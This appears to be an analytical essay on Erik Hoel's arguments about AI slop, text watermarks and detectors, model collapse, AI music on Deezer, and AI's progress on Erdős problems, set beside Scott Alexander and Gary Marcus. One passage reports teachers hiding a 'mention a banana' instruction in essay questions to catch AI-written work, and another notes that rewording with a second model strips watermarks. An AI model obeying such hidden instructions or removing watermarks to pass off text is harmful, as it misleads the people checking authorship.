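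The idea builds on Hoel's own theory of dreams. A neural network trained on too narrow a set of examples can fit them so closely that it fails on anything new, which engineers call overfitting. Hoel's overfitted brain hypothesis is that everyday life does the same to people, and that dreams and stories counteract it by exposing the brain to things that never happen. This gives some reason to worry about bland, predictable text, but much less to worry about the parrots in one AI-generated music video, which have beaks within beaks and eyes within eyes. They are as far from a toddler's daily life as any dream, and Hoel himself calls such videos "dream-slop". He could say that children need strangeness inside a coherent story, but dreams rarely have one.

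Reporters have since found more evidence of exposure than of harm. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026) reprints a New York Times investigation in which reporters watched a popular children's video and then scrolled through YouTube's recommendations for 15 minutes. More than 40 percent of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. The paediatrician Jenny Radesky told the Times that the worst of them might overload a child's mind, and a psychologist suggested that children who grow up with such videos may find fakes harder to spot later. These are informed concerns, but testing Hoel's idea would require comparing children who watch these videos with similar children who watch coherent ones for the same length of time.

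### Would a watermark work?

In one common watermarking scheme, software uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then nudges the model toward green words. A detector that uses the same rule counts the green words. If half the vocabulary is green at every step, a person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones, and the chance of using 140 or more is less than one in ten million. A person who writes a 20-word comment will reach the same proportion, at least 14 green words, about 6 percent of the time. Watermarks are therefore much better at identifying AI-generated essays than AI-generated social media replies, which are among Hoel's main examples.

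Several readers told Hoel that watermarks would fail. One challenged him to name a system that the reader couldn't break, and argued that companies were trying, since OpenAI had hired the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to work on watermarking. Hoel answered that Aaronson had described a working prototype, so OpenAI could make a watermark but was unwilling to use it. He added that if a student asked Claude to reword a ChatGPT essay, Claude's watermark would replace ChatGPT's. The student could look for a removal tool on a dubious website, but probably wouldn't risk a degree by relying on it.

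The readers wanted a mark that survives a determined attacker, whereas Hoel wanted one that catches people who don't try very hard. His example of a student suits his argument because a student has a lot to lose. Someone who runs a profitable video channel has more reason to strip the marks, or to use an open model that never adds them. But people who publish AI text are often careless. Hoel mentions papers published with the phrase "As an A.I. language model" left in. He also told On Point about teachers who hide an instruction to mention a banana in an essay question and wait for the word to turn up. Kim and colleagues recount that ICML's organisers used a similar trick in 2026 and identified several hundred reviews that broke the rules.

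Hoel said there was "no current evidence" that watermarks make a model's output worse. Liang and colleagues, whose study he relied on, mention a 2023 paper that raised this concern, but they also list schemes designed to avoid the problem. Google later tested a watermark on about 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot, and users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally, which favours Hoel's claim. OpenAI confirmed in August 2024 that it was holding back its own text watermark. It said that rewording the text with another model could defeat the watermark, and that the watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

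The European Parliament had already approved the AI Act 16 days before Hoel's essay appeared. The Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, originally starting in August 2026. A 2024 California law requires large providers to include hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. The organisations that wanted to identify AI content in 2026 used detectors instead of waiting for watermarks. Substack and ICML's researchers used Pangram, and the music service Deezer built its own tool. Detectors work without help from AI companies, but they make mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which detectors often classed human reviews as AI-written when AI had only polished them. Even a 1 percent error rate on that many reviews would produce about 500 false accusations.

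### Copies of copies

Hoel also argued that AI companies had an interest in keeping culture free of AI-generated content, because models that train on other models' output get worse. Researchers named this "model collapse" in 2023. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in a July 2024 Nature paper by training each version of a small language model on text from the previous version. By the ninth version, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits.

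Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that the outcome depends on whether developers throw away the older data. In their simplest mathematical model, each version that trains only on its predecessor's output adds one unit of error, so ten versions produce ten units. If every version trains on all earlier data, including the original human text, version n adds at most 1/n² units, and the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) stays below 1.65 units. Old human writing remains available when new slop arrives, so the second case is closer to what developers face. Careless training can still cause collapse, but the models have kept improving.

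Hoel said on the radio that it was a "strange hypocrisy" for companies to keep AI output away from their models while feeding it to people. But developers do train models on AI-written material, such as solutions to mathematics problems that software has checked. They avoid unfiltered output, and nobody filters most of what toddlers watch on YouTube. Hoel's comparison is fairer as a complaint that content goes unchecked than as a complaint that machines made it.

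### The flood in numbers

Hoel told On Point that it wouldn't surprise him if AI already produced 5 percent of online content. He thought he might die in a world where machines had made most of what he read, saw or watched. Deezer publishes figures for checking this in music. In July, Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that AI-generated tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time. Wendel (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that by October the service was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day.

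Hardly anyone listens to fully AI-generated music on Deezer. It accounts for 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, usually because bots played the tracks to collect royalties. If the share is 2 percent and 85 percent of that is fraud, genuine listening to AI music makes up 0.3 percent of all streams. Hoel was right about the flood of material, but it has not displaced human music on Deezer. This is partly because Deezer doesn't recommend the tracks, so they may have a larger audience on services that do.

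Many people also have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Yet of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October, nearly 57 percent already had at least one such track in theirs. One track is little exposure, and Deezer sells its detection software, so it benefits from public concern. Still, the gap supports Hoel's case for labels, which 80 percent of those surveyed wanted.

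However, labels haven't stopped the uploads, which kept rising after Deezer began tagging AI music in June 2025. A label helps listeners avoid AI music, but it doesn't deter uploaders who use bots to stream their tracks. Deezer refuses to pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent, which targets the profit that Hoel blamed for the pollution more directly than a watermark would.

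## Hoel beside Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus

In March 2025, OpenAI released an image model that could redraw a family photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind My Neighbor Totoro, and such pictures filled social media. Labeling them would have made no difference, because everyone already knew that a machine had made them. Two days after the release, in *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse* (2025), Hoel complained that so much imitation makes the originals mean less. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten is among the most widely read in the rationalist community, wrote a long reply. Hoel is closer to Gary Marcus on a different subject, how far to believe AI companies. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that language models alone won't produce general intelligence.

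### From a worn-out word to a worn-out culture

Hoel dates his idea to 2019, when he read a collection of poems by GPT-2, an early language model. Most weren't good, but one line struck him: "Thou hast not a thousand days to tell me thou art beautiful." It sounded like a lover's complaint, though it came from a program that had never loved anyone. Hoel predicted a "semantic apocalypse" in which art and language would lose their meaning. This was the subject of the first essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, which he launched in 2021.

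He saw the Ghibli craze as the start of that apocalypse. The first picture of his children delighted him, but by the third he felt sad. He also compared a crowd scene that had taken a Ghibli artist 15 months with a version he had prompted in 30 seconds. His version was worse, with everyone moving the same way, but he thinks that hardly matters, because enough close imitations will devalue the originals even if none of them is as good.

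To explain how, Hoel turns to semantic satiation, in which a word loses its meaning when someone keeps repeating it. He demonstrates by printing "Ghibli" dozens of times. One suspected cause is that tired neurons respond more weakly, so the signal no longer reaches everything the brain associates with the word. Attention may also shift from the word's meaning to its sound and spelling. Hoel argues that AI imitation is repetition on a mass scale and will drain art of meaning in the same way.

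This last step is an analogy. Satiation happens to one person within a minute or so, and the word soon regains its meaning. A culture has no neurons to tire, and people see Ghibli-style pictures hours or days apart. Hoel's evidence is his own sadness and some posts from people who felt the same.

Experiments on repeated exposure give Hoel mixed support. Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people tend to like unfamiliar words and faces more after seeing them several times. In 2013 the philosopher Aaron Meskin and colleagues found that repeated viewing lowered students' opinion of paintings by Thomas Kinkade, who mass-marketed pictures of glowing cottages, but not of paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. If AI images are more like Kinkade's paintings than Millais's, people will tire of the images. Hoel's argument also requires that they tire of Totoro. A researcher could test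 that by showing one group hundreds of Ghibli imitations and another group none, then playing both groups the film.

Hoel's essay ends with his children watching *Totoro*, which his son picks every weekend. They know the scenes by heart and jump on the couch acting them out, while Hoel expects to feel more distant from the film than before, because it "will just be more Ghibli". The passage is moving, but it counts against his theory, since the children still love *Totoro* after many viewings. The reprint by Germany's cultural institute, the Goethe-Institut, titled *Studio Ghibli style and the draining of meaning*, stops just before this scene, at the question "But who cares?"

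### Ultramarine and Caruso

Alexander's reply, "The Colors of Her Coat", begins with ultramarine, a blue paint that medieval painters made from a stone merchants brought 4,000 miles from Afghanistan. Alexander couldn't find good figures, but he quotes an estimate from the AI model Claude that Europe produced about 30 kilograms a year. Painters saved it for the Virgin Mary's coat, so a peasant saw that perfect blue only in church. Then a German chemist learned to synthesise it, and by the 1960s the artist Yves Klein could cover whole canvases in blue. The phonograph made the tenor Enrico Caruso commonplace in the same way. Once people could hear him at home twenty times a day, a performance in Naples was just "more Caruso".

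Alexander thinks it would be facile to stop worrying just because this has happened before, and none of the consolations he considers fully convinces him. He argues that more music doesn't make up for less profound music, any more than a thousand pleasant one-night stands equal one love affair. Cheap images and colours made anime possible, but if AI can do everything better than people can, it might leave them no new art to turn to. He expects strong AI to make the problem worse, because people will get used to each new wonder.

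Alexander answers that individuals can still choose to pay attention. Anyone can look up a Mozart symphony on YouTube. The writer G. K. Chesterton thought the thousandth sunset could be as beautiful as the first, and Alexander suspects Chesterton was simply describing his own experience. Alexander says someone who can't enjoy Totoro after too many filtered photos has a "skill issue". But he applies this only to a person's own life. Some people won't have the skill, so he supports Hoel's search for a society-wide remedy, though the Ghibli essay doesn't propose one.

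Hoel and Alexander therefore disagree mainly about whether people can undo the loss by trying. Hoel's account gives attention a role in satiation, which makes Alexander's advice plausible. But a word that has lost its meaning through repetition regains it when people leave it alone, and wanting the meaning back doesn't help. If the analogy holds, taking a break from Ghibli pictures might work better than looking at them more closely.

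Alexander's examples also differ from Hoel's. A recording of Caruso preserves Caruso's own singing, while a Ghibli filter produces pictures that nobody at the studio drew, in the style of Hayao Miyazaki, a director who has said he would never want such technology in his work. Recording multiplies copies of a fixed body of work, but if a million people each make ten pictures with a filter, there are ten million new pictures in the same style.

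Whether that matters depends on which of Hoel's arguments one considers. If repetition causes the harm, exact copies should do at least as much of it as rough imitations, and Alexander's comparison is fair. People still listen to Caruso, which suggests the harm is limited. But Hoel was also troubled in 2019 that nobody had meant the line he admired. Recordings and synthetic paint don't raise that problem. One of his first readers wasn't sure whether Beethoven's sonatas would be less enjoyable to play if an algorithm had written them.

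Another reader offered a more hopeful comparison with fast food, which spread across Europe after the war and seemed to displace every local cuisine until a generation raised on it went looking for their grandmothers' recipes. Now both kinds of food are everywhere. The reader's view was that a flood of imitations would likewise eventually make people want the originals more.

### Hoel's doubts about AI progress

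In the Ghibli essay, Hoel dismissed fears of near-term superintelligence, noting that AI "can't even beat Pokémon yet". Google's Gemini finished Pokémon Blue about five weeks later, with help from custom software. Several of Hoel's judgments about what AI can do have held up this poorly, though his questions about how companies present their results have held up better.

In November 2024 he had argued, in *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level*, that language models were stalling. According to press reports, OpenAI's next model, Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Companies were turning to methods that let a model generate and compare many attempts before it answers. Hoel called this "search given a makeover" and thought it would matter "far less than people expect". To illustrate, he asked whether one Einstein or 1,000 undergraduates would be more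 likely to make a breakthrough in physics.

The undergraduates' chances depend on whether someone can check their work. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt. Over 1,000 independent attempts, it has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker can pick it out. Developers can then train the model on its successes, which improves its odds on later attempts. Nobody has an equally reliable checker for novels, which helps explain why Hoel's pessimism held up better for writing than for mathematics.

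He also thought OpenAI might never release a GPT-5. In *GPT-5's debut is slop; Will AI cause the next depression?* (2025), Hoel judged the model from a single screenshot the day before OpenAI launched it in August. In the screenshot, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the model for a thought-provoking show about AI, and one of its suggestions was Devs, which is about a quantum computer. Hoel concluded that the model's "fundamental nature has not changed". The suggestion was a mistake, but one bad answer is little evidence of the best a model can do.

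That October, OpenAI's vice-president for science announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing answers online, as Olson (2025) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*. So Hoel had some reason to title an item in his February 2026 round-up "AI Solving Erdős Problems is (So Far) Mostly Hype". Early that year, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* similarly described AI as "nowhere near" solving major open problems.

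Hoel made his most specific forecast around the same time, in *Bits In, Bits Out* (2026). He argued that because language models had been able to write for years, their effect on writing should predict their effect on everything else. He cited a study of Amazon ratings that found the average book had become worse since 2022, while the top 1,000 books in each category had improved somewhat and the top 100 hadn't changed. He expected the same in mathematics, where the 100 best papers of 2030 would look much like those of 2020.

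On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points forming two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five, the most possible. For large numbers of points, Erdős thought he knew roughly the best arrangement, but the model found better ones. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

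### Dumbo's feather

Three days later, in *But Dumbo could already fly?* (2026), Hoel called the result historic. It met what had been his highest bar for AI, the discovery of new knowledge. But he doubted it proved the new model was much better than earlier ones. The mathematician Xiao Ma had already got the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof. Ma told it that a disproof was known, asked it for profound ideas and had it develop one of them. Hoel compared OpenAI's new model to Dumbo, the elephant who learns that he can fly without his magic feather. He wanted companies to test each new discovery on their older models.

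The hints helped more than Hoel allowed. Telling a model that a conjecture is false keeps it from wasting effort on a proof, and a person who has seen the solution may know which idea to choose. If the older model really could have found the disproof, that would also make AI look more capable, since the public would have had such a model without realising it. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Erdős problem after an amateur, Liam Price, gave it only the problem statement.

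Hoel argued more convincingly that such problems may simply have lacked attention. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues published a shorter, checked version of the disproof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. One of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, thought the same experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one.

His request for controls was also reasonable. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar complaint in a lecture that year, and Epoch AI, a research group, called the methods behind AI's Erdős solutions opaque. Epoch then gave five AI models the same 68 problems, with a budget of $300 for each problem. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who curates a website of Erdős problems, chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting from those still open in August. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved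 none. Two problems are too few to measure how much better one model is than another, but the test shows that these models still couldn't solve most of the hardest Erdős problems at that price.

In May, Hoel asked why AI wasn't solving "tons more math problems." It soon began to solve more of them. AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra that summer, and OpenAI produced a batch of proofs in theoretical computer science and related mathematics. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes seeing among them a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. Hoel's forecast for 2030 has four years to run, but it already looks wrong, because results like these would stand out in any year.

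By September he had changed his objection. In *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest* (2026), he accepted that AI could prove theorems and write a fantasy trilogy with a coherent plot. He now objected that machine proofs may lack the insight that human proofs give other mathematicians. Tao calls proofs without it "odorless". Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding. Hoel had moved the goalposts, as he had joked about doing in May. But the new objection suits him better because it doesn't depend on AI failing, and it is close to his fear about art.

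The same essay shows why he still thought of AI as a tool. OpenAI and a pair of mathematicians had just announced solutions to a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The pair had used AI for a year, and one of them, Tristan Buckmaster, credited the basic idea to two other mathematicians. OpenAI first told Buckmaster that its solution had needed very little human input, but he wrote that an entire team had worked on it.

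### Marcus and the wall

Hoel (2025), in *A Prophecy of Silicon Valley's Fall*, made a prediction that is harder to check. He thought Silicon Valley was at or near its peak and would fall because it had weakened itself from within. His signs included celebrity founders, a start-up with the slogan "Cheat on Everything", and Elon Musk's spell in government, which he thought had achieved almost nothing. He gave no date and said he meant more than the bursting of a financial bubble. Weber (2026), in *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, also mourned the Valley's idealism, but a second essayist's agreement isn't evidence of a fall. The Valley's AI companies have since had their greatest scientific successes.

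Marcus predicts that the AI bubble will burst. When share prices fell in November 2026, he wrote that it "may finally have popped". He is a professor emeritus at New York University and has founded two AI companies, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*. His technical argument goes back to his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall".

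OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls by a regular formula called a power law as developers add computing power and data and make the model larger. By their figures, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent. In Fortune (2025), Marcus recalls objecting that the research measured the wrong things and that the trend couldn't last forever. He told Communications of the ACM that language models resemble the fast, automatic part of human thought and that AI also needs the slower, deliberate part. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, such as those of formal logic.

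In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) pointed to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a neural network suggests proof steps and a formal checker tests them. Four months later, Hoel described the same system as a return to the search methods of the 1970s and took it as a sign that AI was stuck. Marcus has also made wrong forecasts. In the 2024 essay, he expected generative AI to "soon flame out", but the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was reportedly a general-purpose language model. In 2025, he conceded that he hadn't anticipated how well OpenAI's research tool Deep Research might work, but maintained that his 2022 essay was right in most other respects.

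Marcus wants governments to regulate AI much as they regulate medicines. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems should pass a safety review before wide release, and that an agency should monitor them afterwards with the power to recall them. In his 2024 book Taming Silicon Valley, he also calls for legal liability and independent oversight. In May 2026, he and two co-authors complained in Fortune that the United States had 1,200 AI bills and "no good test for any of them". Under his rules, a company could sell any system that passed the review, whereas Hoel's proposed bans would stop some systems however well they performed.

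This reflects their different fears. Marcus worries mostly about unreliable systems, the companies that oversell them and the damage they could do to the economy. Hoel also worries about systems that work, so he would see a reliable neurosymbolic AI as a greater threat, while Marcus would see it as a success. Hoel ended his plateau post by hoping that progress really had slowed, for the sake of human culture and of children who need to find meaning in their own abilities.

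Hoel also disagreed with Marcus by name in that post. He wrote that Marcus used to insist AI couldn't reason about causes, though "they obviously can reason about causation now", and that critics had announced the wall too early "by several orders of magnitude". Yet Marcus, in *CONFIRMED*, had used the same reports about Orion to argue that scaling was running out. In *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, Garrison Lovely, a journalist whom Hoel quotes on the cost of the new methods, credits Marcus with the "wall" phrase.

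Hoel and Marcus also reacted alike to the Erdős result. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called it "clearly impressive" but urged scepticism, two days before Hoel did. Both describe themselves as AI realists, Hoel in *Bits In, Bits Out* and Marcus on the podcast Keen On America. There is no sign that Marcus has answered Hoel, so the only reason to group them is that their views are similar.

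Hoel and Marcus write very differently. Marcus published twelve posts in about a month in October and November 2026, as many as Hoel had published since April. Most respond to the news, and at least five are about markets or company finances. Hoel is more likely to start from a memory. In *Bits In, Bits Out*, he uses a stone axe head he found on a Cornish beach at age ten to introduce his argument that language models are tools. Marcus has more than 123,000 subscribers, about twice as many as Hoel reported in 2025, but his twelve posts drew between 78 and 466 likes each, almost exactly the same range as Hoel's.
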